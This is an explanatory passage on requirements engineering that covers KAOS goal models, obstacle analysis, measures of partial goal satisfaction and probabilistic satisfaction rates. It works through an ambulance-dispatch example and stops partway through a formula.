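# Probabilistic obstacle analysis and partially satisfied goals in goal models

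## What are goal models and obstacles?

Requirements engineering is the part of software engineering that determines what a system should do, and why, before it is built. Requirements engineers can use a goal model, a graph that breaks a system's high-level goals into smaller ones until each can be assigned to a single person, device or program. An obstacle is a condition that can prevent a goal from being met, and obstacle analysis is the search for such conditions at this stage. Probabilistic obstacle analysis also estimates how likely the obstacles are, and uses those estimates to calculate how often the system will meet its high-level goals.

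The goal models described here come from a method called KAOS, short for "Keep All Objectives Satisfied" (van Lamsweerde and Letier, *From Object Orientation to Goal Orientation*, 2003). Axel van Lamsweerde and Emmanuel Letier, computer scientists at the Université catholique de Louvain in Belgium, added obstacles to the method in *Integrating obstacles in goal-driven requirements engineering* (1998) and expanded the work in *Handling Obstacles in Goal-Oriented Requirements Engineering* (2000). They took the idea from Colin Potts, who in 1995 had looked for obstacles informally by walking through scenarios of people using software.

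Obstacle analysis starts from the premise that first drafts of goals are too ideal. For example, an ambulance dispatching system may not always meet the goal "A nearby ambulance sets off promptly for every incident", because the nearest free vehicle may be far away, choosing a vehicle may take too long, or the caller may give a confused location. If the requirements don't cover these cases, the software won't handle them.

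### Goals and who is responsible for them

When someone reports an incident to an ambulance service, the dispatching software allocates an ambulance, the crew receives an order, and the crew drives to the scene. In KAOS, the word "system" covers the software, the telephones and radio terminals, and the people. KAOS calls each active component an agent.

A goal states what the system should bring about or keep true. The top goal in this example is that an ambulance is on the scene within 14 minutes of the report. No single agent can achieve that, so the model needs subgoals. *Assessing requirements-related risks through probabilistic goals and obstacles* (Cailliau and van Lamsweerde, 2013) splits the goal in two. The service must allocate an ambulance within 1 minute of the report, and that ambulance must be on the scene within 13 minutes of being allocated. The second subgoal is split again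 at mobilisation, when the ambulance has a crew and the incident's location as its destination. The ambulance must be mobilised within 2 minutes of allocation and arrive within 11 minutes of mobilisation.

The splitting stops at leaf goals, which each belong to a single agent. A leaf goal is a requirement if its agent is the software under development, and an assumption (many later texts say "expectation") if its agent is part of the environment, such as a crew or a radio network. For example, allocating an ambulance is a requirement on the dispatching software, while arriving within 11 minutes is an assumption about the crew. Developers can make the software meet its requirements, but in general nobody can enforce an assumption, so the top goal can fail even if the software is flawless.

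Goal models also contain domain properties, which are statements of fact about the world in which the system runs. They remain true regardless of what the software does. For example, an ambulance has at most one incident allocated to it at a time. Managers can negotiate a goal, weaken it or give it a lower priority, but they can't do this with a domain property.

### The goal in temporal logic

KAOS lets analysts write goals in temporal logic, a language for statements whose truth changes over time. The top goal becomes:

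IncidentReported ⇒ ◊≤14 min AmbulanceOnScene

IncidentReported and AmbulanceOnScene are statements that are each true or false at any given moment. The diamond ◊ means "at some moment from now on", and the subscript ≤14 min puts a deadline on it. IncidentReported ⇒ … is short for □(IncidentReported → …), where the box □ means "at every moment from now on" and the single arrow → is the ordinary "if … then". The whole formula means that whenever an incident is reported, an ambulance is on the scene within 14 minutes.

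A formula like this divides all possible histories of the system, called behaviours in the literature, into those that meet the goal and those that violate it. Some goals, such as "reduce the stress on dispatchers", can't be used to divide behaviours this way. KAOS calls them soft goals and uses them to compare designs. Obstacle analysis deals with goals that are clearly either met or violated.

### Refinement

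Breaking a goal into subgoals is called refinement. An AND-refinement is a set of subgoals that together are enough for the parent goal, like the 1-minute and 13-minute subgoals above. An OR-refinement offers alternative sets, any one of which is enough, and each alternative amounts to a different design. For example, London's ambulance service could allocate ambulances from anywhere in the city, or only from the division where the incident occurred. According to van Lamsweerde and Letier, the service originally allocated ambulances by division, stopped doing so in the computerised system that failed in 1992, and went back to it in the redesign.

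A good AND-refinement meets three conditions. In these conditions, G stands for the parent goal, SG1 to SGn for its subgoals and Dom for the known domain properties, and ⊨ means "logically implies".

- The refinement is complete if {SG1, …, SGn, Dom} ⊨ G, so that meeting every subgoal is sufficient for meeting the parent. One minute plus thirteen makes fourteen, so the split above passes. If the second subgoal allowed 14 minutes, an ambulance could arrive 15 minutes after the report with both subgoals met, and the refinement would be incomplete.
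- It is consistent if the subgoals and domain properties do not contradict one another, that is, if at least one behaviour satisfies them all.
- It is minimal if dropping any subgoal breaks the implication. Adding "the ambulance is mobilised within 2 minutes of allocation" next to the 13-minute subgoal would violate this, because arrival within 13 minutes is already enough.

Consistent goals can still clash in some situations. For example, "stay with the incident you have" and "always go to the nearest incident" are consistent because they clash only when a nearer call comes in. KAOS treats such pairs as potential conflicts and analyses them separately. Incomplete refinements are the more dangerous fault, because a requirement is missing when the subgoals don't imply the parent goal.

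Analysts rarely prove these conditions from scratch, because they can reuse patterns already proved correct. The split at allocation follows the milestone pattern, which adds an intermediate point between the report and the arrival. The ambulance model uses another pattern, division into cases, for mobilisation, because a vehicle may be at its station or already on the road when the order comes.

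### Deriving an obstacle

An obstacle O to a goal G must satisfy two conditions. First, the obstacle and the domain properties Dom must together imply that the goal fails, written {O, Dom} ⊨ ¬G. Second, the obstacle must be consistent with the domain properties, so that it could happen. "The ambulance has two incidents at once and reaches neither in time" fails the second condition because the domain property above rules it out. The same property does suggest a genuine obstacle, in which a dispatcher reallocates the ambulance to a second incident before it has reached the first.

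Van Lamsweerde and Letier recommend looking for obstacles to leaf goals, since negating a high-level goal gives only a vague high-level obstacle ("no ambulance came in time") that still needs a lot of work. The basic technique is to negate the leaf goal and reason backwards through domain properties. A small case from van Lamsweerde, in *Risk-driven Engineering of Requirements for Dependable Systems*, shows how this works. The leaf goal is that an allocated ambulance is mobilised by telephone at the next moment:

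Allocated ⇒ ○ MobilizedByPhone

The circle ○ means "at the next moment", one tick of whatever clock the model uses. The derivation then takes three steps.

1. Negate the goal. This gives ◊(Allocated ∧ ○ ¬MobilizedByPhone), where ∧ means "and": sooner or later there is an allocated ambulance that is not mobilised a moment later. That is true of every failure, and so not yet informative.
2. Find a domain property that states a necessary condition for mobilisation. Here it is MobilizedByPhone ⇒ CrewResponsive: a crew that mobilises by telephone must be responsive. Turned around, this becomes ¬CrewResponsive ⇒ ¬MobilizedByPhone.
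3. Replace the effect by its cause. The result is ◊(Allocated ∧ ○ ¬CrewResponsive): sooner or later there is an allocated ambulance whose crew does not respond.

The unresponsive crew is the obstacle. The analyst can repeat the last two steps with other necessary conditions. The ambulance must be ready, so an unready ambulance is a second obstacle. A crew needs a working telephone to respond, so a broken telephone is a more specific cause of the first obstacle. If nobody has written down the domain properties yet, the analyst can also use this method to collect them by asking ambulance staff what has to be true for a crew to set off.

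Obstacles can also be found more automatically. A model checker, a program that searches a system's possible behaviours, finds one run in which the goal fails (the service allocates, but the crew ignores the call) and one in which it succeeds. A learning program then looks for a general condition that covers the failure and excludes the success. In van Lamsweerde's example, this gives the same obstacle, an unresponsive crew, apart from the one-tick difference.

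Obstacles also form trees. The root of each tree is the negation of a leaf goal, which is broken down through AND- and OR-refinements into leaf obstacles. For example, a mobilised ambulance may arrive late because it is lost, stuck in traffic, or broken down. It gets lost if the crew does not know the area and the satellite navigation is out of order. Obstacle trees resemble fault trees, except that each one is attached to a stated goal.

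Ideally, the set of obstacles in the tree is complete, meaning that the absence of all of them guarantees the goal, given the domain properties Dom: {¬O1, …, ¬On, Dom} ⊨ G. This guarantee depends on the domain properties being true. For example, unresponsive crews, unready ambulances and dead telephones make a complete set only if the model also includes the property that a responsive crew with a ready ambulance and a working telephone always mobilises. The modeller has to assume this property. If crews sometimes refuse an order, the proof is still valid, but the goal can fail even when none of the three obstacles occurs.

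### Identify, assess, resolve

Finding obstacles is the first step of a cycle. The second step is to assess how likely each obstacle is and how severe its consequences are. The consequences also have likelihoods, which can differ from the obstacle's. For example, the navigation device may fail without the ambulance getting lost. The third step is to resolve the obstacles that matter by adding countermeasures, which are new or changed goals that prevent an obstacle or limit its effect.

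One obstacle usually allows several countermeasures. In London, crews sometimes took a different vehicle from the one the software had allocated. The service could stop ambulances from leaving a station without an order. It could accept the swap and have the crew tell the radio operator, so that the software has a record of which vehicle has gone. Or it could leave the incident's location off the printed order and show it only on the terminal inside the allocated vehicle. Van Lamsweerde and Letier point out that this last option is risky if the terminals tend to break down. Because a countermeasure can introduce new obstacles, the analysis repeats until the remaining obstacles are acceptable.

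### Dozens of obstacles and no way to rank them

Van Lamsweerde and Letier tried the method on the London system, whose two breakdowns in October and November 1992 had led to a public inquiry. They report that their obstacles cover the problems that occurred, but they reconstructed the goal model from the inquiry's own report, with the failures already known, which weakens this evidence. The exercise does show how many obstacles a systematic search produces. For two subgoals (mobilising the allocated ambulance, and knowing that it is mobilised), their lists have 35 entries, not counting the finer causes under some of them. Eight entries are marked with something that happened in 1992, such as radio blackspots or crews pressing buttons in the wrong order. The others include an unreadable printout and an order delivered to the wrong station.

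Van Lamsweerde and Letier agree that deciding which of the 35 obstacles to spend money on depends on their likelihood and severity, but they call that analysis "outside the scope of this paper". They offer a rule of thumb, which is to prefer the countermeasure that resolves more obstacles when two have similar costs. This rule gives every obstacle equal weight, so an unreadable printout matters as much as a congested radio channel.

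By definition, a system satisfies a goal only if every one of its possible behaviours does, so one late ambulance in ten thousand violates the 14-minute goal just as one in two would. An obstacle needs to occur in only one feasible behaviour to count.

Weakening the goal only moves the problem to another part of the model. An analyst can replace "a mobilised ambulance arrives" with "a mobilised ambulance arrives unless it breaks down on the way", and the breakdown is no longer an obstacle to that goal. But the patient still needs an ambulance, so a neighbouring goal has to become stricter and require every report to lead to the mobilisation of an ambulance that does not break down. The model still has no figure for how many breakdowns are tolerable.

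Under the ORCON standard, British ambulances were to arrive within 14 minutes in at least 95% of cases, but the logic of 1998 and 2000 cannot express the percentage. As late as 2013, Cailliau and van Lamsweerde found no systematic technique for the assessment step and no support for goals of the form "in at least X% of cases". Cailliau (2018) notes in *Software Requirements Engineering* that X was 100 for every goal in the existing framework.

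## What can it mean for a goal to be partly satisfied?

The ORCON standard allowed British ambulances to miss the 14-minute goal in up to 5% of cases. A service that just meets the standard partly satisfies the goal, in the sense that most but not all callers get an ambulance in time. But requirements engineers also call a goal partly satisfied when a system narrowly misses it, or when someone gives the system a score such as 0.8 for it. These are different quantities, and researchers who work on goal models sometimes confuse them.

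Suppose an ambulance should arrive within 14 minutes of the report but takes 15. If satisfaction is a share of cases, this call is a failure, and getting a percentage requires counting many calls. If satisfaction is a margin, the service missed the goal by one minute. If satisfaction is a degree, it depends on a scoring rule that someone has to choose. For example, the rule might give 1 for arrivals up to 14 minutes and 0 for arrivals from 20 minutes on, with the score falling linearly in between. The late ambulance then scores 5/6, or about 0.83.

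| Arrival | Share of cases | Margin | Degree under this rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 minutes | counts as a success | 1 minute to spare | 1 |
| 15 minutes | counts as a failure | 1 minute late | 0.83 |
| 60 minutes | counts as a failure | 46 minutes late | 0 |

The choice of measure can reverse a comparison between two services. Suppose service A reaches 95 of every 100 callers in 10 minutes and the other five in an hour, while service B reaches 90 in 13 minutes and the other ten in 15. Only A meets the 95% standard. Yet A's late ambulances are late by a total of 230 minutes, against 10 for B, and A's average degree of satisfaction is also lower (0.95 against 0.98). Whether five very long waits are worse than ten slightly late arrivals is a medical question, and choosing one of these measures means taking a position on it.

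Very different outcomes can also have the same average degree of satisfaction. An ambulance service scores 0.83 if every ambulance is one minute late, and also if 83 out of 100 are on time and 17 never come.

### Labels, evidence, weights and fuzzy goals

Degrees of satisfaction have the longest history in goal modelling, although the earliest were words rather than numbers. The NFR framework, which John Mylopoulos's group in Toronto developed from 1992, treats non-functional requirements, which are qualities such as security or speed, as soft goals. *The NFR Framework in Action*, a chapter of a book by Chung, Nixon and colleagues (2000), applies the framework to a system for managing credit card accounts. Each soft goal gets a label. "Satisficed" means that the design meets the goal well enough. The term comes from the economist Herbert Simon, who used it for accepting a solution that is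 good enough but may not be the best. "Denied" means that the design does not meet the goal well enough, and both labels have weaker versions.

The developer first accepts or rejects the design choices at the bottom of the graph. A procedure then carries the labels upwards. A link marked "+" passes a label on unchanged, and a link marked "–" reverses it. Storing accounts uncompressed takes up room, so accepting that choice denies the soft goal of saving space. The soft goal for response time receives two favourable labels and one unfavourable one, because uncompressed storage and an index both speed the system up, but checking every user against eligibility rules slows it down. The developer must resolve this conflict, and decides that an optimised check won't take much time and labels the soft goal satisficed, though the rules would also have allowed another developer to choose "denied".

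*Reasoning with Goal Models* (Giorgini, Mylopoulos and colleagues, 2002) replaced these interventions with fixed rules. The method separately records the evidence that each goal is satisfied and the evidence that it is denied, rating each as full, partial or none. Under an AND-refinement, the parent takes the weakest evidence of satisfaction among its subgoals and the strongest evidence of denial. A goal can have both kinds of evidence at once, which the method reports as a conflict.

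In the numerical version, Giorgini and colleagues treat evidence as a probability from 0 to 1. An AND-refinement multiplies the subgoals' satisfaction values, and an OR-refinement combines two values p and q as p + q − pq. The weight on a "+" link is the probability that the target goal is satisfied, given that the source goal is.

They tried this on a fictitious model of an American car manufacturer whose top goal is a higher return on investment. In one run, the goal ends with 0.8 for satisfaction and 0.4 for denial. These add up to 1.2, so they can't be the probabilities of meeting and missing the same goal. They are better understood as amounts of evidence for and against it, and Cailliau warns that experts may overlook that one is not simply 1 minus the other. The 0.8 comes from the weight the modellers put on the link from "yen rises" to "increase foreign earnings", which is passed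 up to the top goal unchanged when the yen rises. In a previous run with the same inputs, except that the yen had not risen, the top goal's satisfaction was 0.

Defect Detection and Prevention (DDP), a risk method from NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, uses different kinds of numbers. *A Risk Centric Model for Value Maximization* (Cornford and Feather, 2002) describes it as giving each objective a weight for its importance and each risk a likelihood, which users usually leave at 1. Each pairing of a risk with an objective has an impact, the proportion of the objective that would be lost if the risk occurred. Impacts are added, so two risks with impacts of 0.7 and 0.6 on the same objective have a combined impact of 1.3. According to Cailliau, DDP caps the sum at 1 when calculating how much of a requirement survives, but the uncapped sum is a better guide to how much risk remains to be removed.

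Probabilities don't combine this way. If 0.7 and 0.6 were the chances that two independent causes defeat the objective, the combined chance would be 1 − 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.88. An impact can still have a clear meaning when an objective can be achieved in portions. For example, a spacecraft that returns half its images has arguably lost half of its imaging objective. It is much less clear what losing 70% of "an ambulance arrives within 14 minutes" would mean on a single call.

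Fuzzy goals come from work on software that adapts while it runs. Fuzzy logic lets a statement be true to any degree between 0 and 1. RELAX, a structured language for requirements, uses it to give meaning to phrases such as "as early as possible" and "as many as possible", so that a running system can loosen a goal when conditions are bad. Luciano Baresi, Liliana Pasquale and Paola Spoletini use adaptive goals to prescribe what a system can change when it violates an ordinary goal. They divide the ordinary goals into crisp goals, which the system must meet in full, and fuzzy goals. Each fuzzy goal has a membership function, such as the straight line from 14 to 20 minutes above, which converts an observed value into a degree of satisfaction.

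Cailliau describes this work as concerned with how close a goal is to full satisfaction, rather than the probability of satisfying it. The late ambulance's 0.83 involves no uncertainty, because its arrival time is known to the minute.

### Two objections and a reply

In *Reasoning about Partial Goal Satisfaction for Requirements and Design Engineering* (2004), Letier and van Lamsweerde object to most scores of this kind, including quantitative versions of the NFR framework, DDP's numbers and fuzzy values. They ask what the numbers mean and where they come from.

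Their example compares two designs for an ambulance service against four soft goals. The scores could look like this:

| Soft goal | Design A | Design B |
|---|---|---|
| Fast call taking | 0.1 | 0.7 |
| Fast allocation | 0.7 | 0.1 |
| Accurate allocation | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| Ambulances available | 0.3 | 0.5 |

The two speed goals contribute to "fast mobilisation", which has a weight of 3, and the other two contribute to "close mobilisation", which has a weight of 5. Both of these contribute to the top soft goal, "fast intervention". If the goals within each pair count equally, A scores 0.40 overall and B scores 0.53. But these scores don't measure minutes, a share of calls, or anything else in the ambulance service, so they don't make the vague soft goal any more precise.

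Observation could not correct the weights either. If another analyst swaps the 3 and the 5, and counts fast allocation three times as heavily as fast call taking, A scores higher, by 0.49 to 0.38. Managers could build either design, time every ambulance for a year, and still not know which analyst had the right weights. Asking stakeholders to compare goals in pairs lets analysts check whether the answers are consistent, as Letier and van Lamsweerde acknowledge, but consistent answers can still be wrong.

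I̶n̶ practice the objections apply more strongly to some scores than to others.

A fuzzy degree for response time is calculated from a measured time, so two people using the same membership function will get the same score. They may disagree about whether the score should reach zero at 20 minutes or at 25, and no measurement will settle that. Someone also had to choose the 14 minutes and the 95% in a percentage target, but the target keeps that choice visible and separate from the measurement. Letier and van Lamsweerde don't avoid weights entirely either. For the many systems with conflicting goals, such as speed and cost, they suggest adding techniques for decisions with several criteria, which usually means asking people how much each criterion matters.

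The best argument for labels is that they need no data. When a team is choosing between designs that exist only on paper, there may be nothing to time or count, but a label can still record that a design helps security and harms speed. The NFR graph also records the reasons for each decision, so a later developer can reopen it if sales volumes rise or priorities change. *Supporting Early Decision-Making in the Presence of Uncertainty* (2014) also treats "what if?" analysis of goal models as a way to compare alternatives while much is still uncertain. Even van Lamsweerde, in *Reasoning About Alternative Requirements Options* (2009), calls qualitative methods "quick and cheap" for rough early evaluation.

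His own example suggests how rough they are. A meeting scheduler can learn when people are free by emailing them, reading their electronic diaries, or assuming default hours. He labels the options and propagates the labels upwards, and both email and electronic diaries end up as "undetermined" at the top. The diary option looks slightly worse only before the final merge, where one of its labels is "denied".

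Van Lamsweerde then proposes a lighter alternative to probability distributions, in which each soft goal gets a gauge variable, such as the expected number of times the scheduler has to contact a participant. The score is

score = 1 − |ideal value − estimated value| / maximum acceptable value

Email takes two contacts. The ideal is zero and the maximum is four, so email scores 0.5 on this goal. When all four soft goals are weighted by importance, email scores 0.74 overall, electronic diaries 0.55 and default hours 0.45. Anyone can check the number of contacts, but the importance weights are still a matter of opinion.

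Earlier in the same paper, van Lamsweerde estimates the scores directly, and each score is the share of cases in which the option satisfies the soft goal. Email gets 0.50 for contacts on that scale too, but the later 0.50 measures distance from an ideal. Because the two scales measure different things, the close agreement between his two sets of totals (0.73 and 0.74 for email) is weaker support than it looks.

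Members of the group that developed the evidence labels later added measurable quantities. *Multi-Objective Reasoning with Constrained Goal Models* (Nguyen, Sebastiani and colleagues, 2016) attaches attributes such as cost and working time to goals. In its meeting scheduler example, scheduling by hand takes three hours and phoning the participants takes two, so a design that does both can't meet a requirement to finish in under five hours.

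### Quality variables and objective functions

Letier and van Lamsweerde's alternative leaves the wording of the goal alone and attaches two things to it. A quality variable is a measurable random quantity with a definition in terms of the application. Response time, for instance, is the time between the first report of an incident and the arrival of the first ambulance. The definition has to include a sample space, the set of cases over which the quantity varies, which here is all reported incidents. An objective function is a quantity calculated from quality variables that the analyst wants to maximise or minimise. It has a target value and, optionally, the value that the current system achieves. The 14-minute goal has two:

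| Objective function | Aim | Target | Current |
|---|---|---|---|
| P(response time ≤ 8 minutes) | maximise | 50% | 35% |
| P(response time ≤ 14 minutes) | maximise | 95% | 80% |

P stands for probability. The targets come from the government standard, but Letier and van Lamsweerde give no source for the current values. The quality variable records margins in minutes, and the objective functions convert them into shares of cases. Anyone with the full distribution of response times can therefore work out how many calls are late and how late they are.

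An analyst can find the quality variables from the conditions in a goal. "An ambulance arrives" suggests a yes/no variable for whether an ambulance ever reaches the incident, and "within 14 minutes" suggests response time. An obstacle such as a wrong destination may reappear as a quality variable, but analysts use obstacles to identify what might go wrong and quality variables to help estimate how much.

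The sample space can change the meaning of a target. Letier and van Lamsweerde's second case is a mine with a pump and a water alarm. The alarm should fail no more than once in every 10,000 times the water becomes critical. False alarms should occur in no more than 1 in 1,000 eight-hour shifts, because a false alarm results in a lost shift. The two rates have different denominators, so they can't be meaningfully compared directly.

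For analysts who want the percentage in the formal goal, Letier and van Lamsweerde use PCTL, a temporal logic with probabilities. In the simplified notation used earlier, the goal becomes:

IncidentReported ⇒ Pr≥95% ◊≤14 min AmbulanceOnScene

This requires a 95% chance of a timely arrival in every situation where someone reports an incident, including a call from the edge of the city on a busy night. The objective function in the table is weaker. It requires only 95% across all incidents, so easy calls can make up for hard ones.

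Choosing the wrong objective function can lead to the wrong design. Letier and van Lamsweerde mention average response time as another possible measure for the same goal. Of the two imaginary services compared above, the one with the hour-long waits has the better average, 12.5 minutes against 13.2.

### Adding up the delays

To calculate an objective function, the analyst needs to know how the quality variables of a goal depend on those of its subgoals. Letier and van Lamsweerde write this down as a refinement equation. For the ambulance goal it is:

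response time = mobilisation time + distance + delay on the road

Mobilisation time runs from the report until an ambulance has its orders. Distance is the expected driving time from the ambulance to the incident, and the delay is the difference between the actual and expected driving times. A second equation covers the incidents that never get an ambulance. This happens if the service mobilises no ambulance or sends one to the wrong place, or if the ambulance fails on the way.

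Countermeasures change the equations. If the service can detect that an ambulance has failed and send another, the incident is no longer lost, but the response takes longer. To model this, Letier and van Lamsweerde double the three terms above and add the time needed to detect the failure. Doubling is a simplification because it assumes that the second attempt takes exactly as long as the first.

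Some relationships are not sums. The distance to the nearest available ambulance depends on how many are free and on whether the dispatchers know it. For a square city with sides of length L, the model uses

P(distance ≤ x) = 1 − (1 − x²/L²)ⁿ

Here x²/L² is the share of the city within reach, and n is the number of free ambulances that the records show as free. The bracket is the chance that a given ambulance is out of reach, and raising it to the power n gives the chance that all of them are. If 1% of the city is within reach and 100 ambulances are free, the chance that at least one is close enough is 63%. If the records wrongly show ten of them as busy, the chance drops to 60%.

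The inputs are probability distributions for the variables at the bottom of the model. Adding averages is easy, but the share of calls answered within 14 minutes depends on the whole distribution of the total, and the way to get it is convolution. Take two stages that each last one or two minutes with equal chance, independently of each other. A total of three minutes can arise as 1 + 2 or as 2 + 1. Each combination has a probability of ¼, so the total is three minutes with probability ½. For delays that can take any positive value, the sum over combinations becomes an integral:

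f₀(x) = ∫₀ˣ f₁(t) f₂(x − t) dt

The functions f₁ and f₂ are the probability densities of the two delays, and f₀ is the density of their total. If the total is x and the first stage takes t, the second must take x − t. The formula multiplies the densities for each such pair of delays and adds up the products. Multiplying them is valid only if the delays are independent, so Letier and van Lamsweerde assume that all the variables at the bottom of the model are independent.

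Suppose call taking and allocation each take one minute on average, and both times follow an exponential distribution, in which short times are common and long ones increasingly rare. Each stage then finishes within a minute on 63% of calls, and both do on 40%. But by convolution, the two stages together finish within two minutes on 59% of calls, because a quick allocation can make up for slow call taking. An analyst who set a one-minute limit for each stage and multiplied the success rates would underestimate the share of calls that finish within two minutes by 19 percentage points.

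### Three dispatch systems

Letier and van Lamsweerde used their equations to compare three ways of running the London service, each with 300 ambulances. The first is the old paper-based system. The second, S1, automates call taking and the allocation of ambulances but still sends orders by radio. The third, S2, also automates the orders, which makes mobilisation faster, but without radio contact the staff take longer to notice that an order has failed.

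| | Paper-based | S1 | S2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean call-taking time | 60 s | 50 s | 50 s |
| Mean allocation time | 60 s | 30 s | 30 s |
| Mean allocation error, in driving time | 90 s | 30 s | 30 s |
| Mean mobilisation time | 80 s | 80 s | 50 s |
| Mean time to detect a failed mobilisation | 2 min | 2 min | 4 min |
| Calls reached within 8 minutes | 30% | 47% | 52% |
| Calls reached within 14 minutes | 84% | 93% | 95% |

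Most of the improvement comes from S1. Only S2 reaches both targets, and it has nothing to spare on the 14-minute one.

The inputs, however, are "plausible (but fictitious)". Letier and van Lamsweerde say the results are for comparing designs and should not be taken as accurate predictions. Using them this way is reasonable for the paper-based system and S1, which differ by 17 points at 8 minutes. It is less convincing for S1 and S2, which differ by 2 points at 14 minutes. Judging whether S2 meets a 95% standard falls outside this use, because it doesn't compare designs.

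They also tested S2 under worse conditions. In the original calculation, the records show an unavailable ambulance as free 1% of the time and a free one as unavailable 2% of the time, and 1% of mobilisations of available ambulances fail. Raising these rates to 5%, 10% and 10% lowers S2's results to 45% within 8 minutes and 90% within 14, both below S1's results at its original rates. So if automating the orders makes the records and mobilisations this much less reliable, S1 is the better design. The wrong button presses and radio blackspots of 1992 make that a realistic worry.

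Data could show these numbers to be wrong, which is their advantage over scores. For the paper-based system, the model gives 30% and 84%, while the current values in the goal's specification are 35% and 80%. If the specification's figures had come from real records, the analyst would know that the model produces too few very fast responses and too few slow ones, and could look for the faulty equation or input. Analysts can also work backwards from the 95% target to find the highest error rate in the ambulance records that still allows the service to meet it. That rate then becomes a requirement on whoever keeps the records.

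Van Lamsweerde calls this method more accurate but more "heavyweight" than gauge variables, and Cailliau notes that analysts have to devise new variables and equations for each application. The link to obstacles is also incomplete, because Letier and van Lamsweerde say that quality variables and equations can be defined for obstacles too but leave out the details for lack of space. The later work by Cailliau and van Lamsweerde starts from the obstacles and needs only a probability for each one to calculate the goal's satisfaction rate.

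## How do obstacle probabilities become a satisfaction rate for the top goal?

An ambulance service may know how often its navigation devices fail and its vehicles break down, but not how many callers wait too long as a result. Cailliau and van Lamsweerde proposed a way to calculate this in *A Probabilistic Framework for Goal-Oriented Risk Analysis* (2012) and expanded it in their 2013 paper. The calculation starts with a probability for each leaf obstacle and works up the obstacle tree to a leaf goal, then up the goal model to the top goal. Each step uses a short formula that depends on how the parent obstacle or goal breaks down.

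### Satisfaction rate and violation severity

The satisfaction rate of a goal is the probability that the system satisfies it. Cailliau and van Lamsweerde define it by counting the possible behaviours of the system:

satisfaction rate = (behaviours in which the goal's condition arises and its target follows) / (behaviours in which the condition arises)

For the mobilisation goal, the condition is that the service allocates an ambulance, and the target is that the crew mobilises within 2 minutes. If an allocation occurs in four possible behaviours and a timely mobilisation follows in three of them, the satisfaction rate is 0.75. Behaviours without an allocation don't count. They logically satisfy the goal, because an "if … then" statement is true whenever its "if" part is false, but including them would let a service raise its satisfaction rate by allocating fewer ambulances.

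The required satisfaction rate is the lowest rate that is acceptable, and it usually comes from a regulation, a standard or the people who commission the system. For the 14-minute goal it is 0.95, under the ORCON standard. An ordinary goal, which allows no exceptions, has a required satisfaction rate of 1. The gap between the two rates is the violation severity:

violation severity = required satisfaction rate − satisfaction rate

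An ambulance service that reaches 90% of callers in time has a violation severity of 0.05, because five more calls per hundred are late than the standard allows. Severity here measures how many extra calls are late, not how late the ambulances are.

The formal definition of an obstacle's probability is the share of all possible behaviours in which the obstacle occurs, but the worked example uses the share of *mobilised* ambulances that get stuck in traffic, which is 2%. The correct figure for the formulas is the narrower one. If only half of all behaviours included a mobilisation, ambulances would get stuck in 1% of all behaviours, and an analyst who used that figure would underestimate the effect of traffic on mobilised ambulances by half.

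Probabilities also allow a looser definition of an obstacle. In the original logic, an obstacle had to make its goal fail. In the 2012 and 2013 papers, it needs only some chance of doing so, so an ambulance crew getting lost counts as an obstacle even though the crew may still arrive in time. Taken literally, this condition admits almost anything. For example, if ambulances are ever late on a Tuesday, then "the call comes in on a Tuesday" is an obstacle. Cailliau's 2018 thesis tightened the condition by requiring an obstacle to make failure more likely than it is in general.

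### From leaf obstacles to a late ambulance

The worked example uses the obstacle tree for late arrival. A mobilised ambulance misses its 11-minute limit if it is lost, stuck in traffic or broken down. It gets lost only if the area is unfamiliar and the navigation device doesn't work.

| Obstacle | Share of mobilised ambulances | Chance of causing the obstacle above it |
|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliar area | 20% | 95% (both together) |
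| Navigation not working | 10% | 95% (both together) |
| Lost | to be calculated | 99% |
| Stuck in traffic | 2% | 98% |
| Broken down | 0.5% | 100% |

These percentages illustrate what a service's records might show, so the result demonstrates the arithmetic and does not measure any real service's performance.

The formula for an AND-refined obstacle O with subobstacles SO₁ and SO₂ is

P(O) = P(SO₁) × P(SO₂) × P(O | SO₁, SO₂)

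where the vertical bar means "given". Both subobstacles have to occur, and their combination then has to lead to the parent. Multiplying the first two probabilities assumes that they are independent, in other words that devices fail as often in familiar areas as in unfamiliar ones. For the lost ambulance, the formula gives

0.2 × 0.1 × 0.95 = 0.019

Out of 1,000 mobilised ambulances, 200 are in unfamiliar areas, 20 of those have no working navigation, and 19 of those 20 get lost.

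An OR-refined obstacle needs only one of its subobstacles. Adding up their probabilities would count an ambulance twice if it is both lost and stuck. The formula avoids this by working out the chance that none of the subobstacles leads to the parent, and subtracting it from 1:

P(O) = 1 − [1 − P(SO₁) × P(O | SO₁)] × [1 − P(SO₂) × P(O | SO₂)] × …

Each bracket is the chance that an ambulance escapes one cause of late arrival. For getting lost it is 1 − 0.01881 = 0.98119, for traffic 1 − 0.0196 = 0.9804, and for breakdowns 0.995. The probability of late arrival is therefore

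1 − 0.98119 × 0.9804 × 0.995 = 0.0429

Simple addition would give 0.0434, so the correction hardly matters for rare obstacles. It matters a lot for common ones, because adding the probabilities of two obstacles that each occur in 60% of cases would give 120%.

The OR formula also relies on a complete list of causes. In this model, an ambulance that isn't lost, stuck or broken down always arrives in time. Any cause the analyst overlooks, such as a closed bridge, counts as having zero probability, so the calculated rate will be too high.

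The next step crosses from the obstacle tree to the goal model. If RO is the root obstacle and LG the leaf goal, then

1 − P(LG) = P(RO) × P(¬LG | RO)

The left side is the probability that the goal fails, which happens when the root obstacle occurs and defeats the goal. Here the root obstacle is the negation of the goal, so the goal always fails when the obstacle occurs, and the satisfaction rate of the leaf goal is 1 − 0.0429 = 0.957. If several separate obstacles threatened the same leaf goal, the analyst would multiply the probabilities that each one does not defeat it, as in the OR formula.

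### From the leaf goals to the 14-minute goal

For the other leaf goals, Cailliau and van Lamsweerde give the satisfaction rates without the obstacles behind them.

| Leaf goal | Satisfaction rate |
|---|---|
| Service allocates an ambulance within 1 minute of the report | 0.98 |
| Ambulance already on the road mobilises | 0.98 |
| Ambulance at its station mobilises by fax | 0.90 |
| Ambulance at its station mobilises by telephone | 0.95 |
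| Mobilised ambulance arrives within 11 minutes | 0.957 |

The general rule for a goal G with subgoals SG₁ and SG₂ has three terms:

P(G) = P(SG₁, SG₂) + P(SG₁, ¬SG₂) × P(G | SG₁, ¬SG₂) + P(¬SG₁, SG₂) × P(G | ¬SG₁, SG₂)

The first term is the probability that the system meets both subgoals, which guarantees the parent goal because the refinement is complete. The other two terms cover behaviours in which the system meets only one subgoal and that one is enough to satisfy the parent. No term covers missing both subgoals, because Cailliau and van Lamsweerde assume that a single design has no other way to reach the parent goal.

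The fax and the telephone need this general rule. A crew at its station will set off if either order gets through, so both conditional probabilities are 1:

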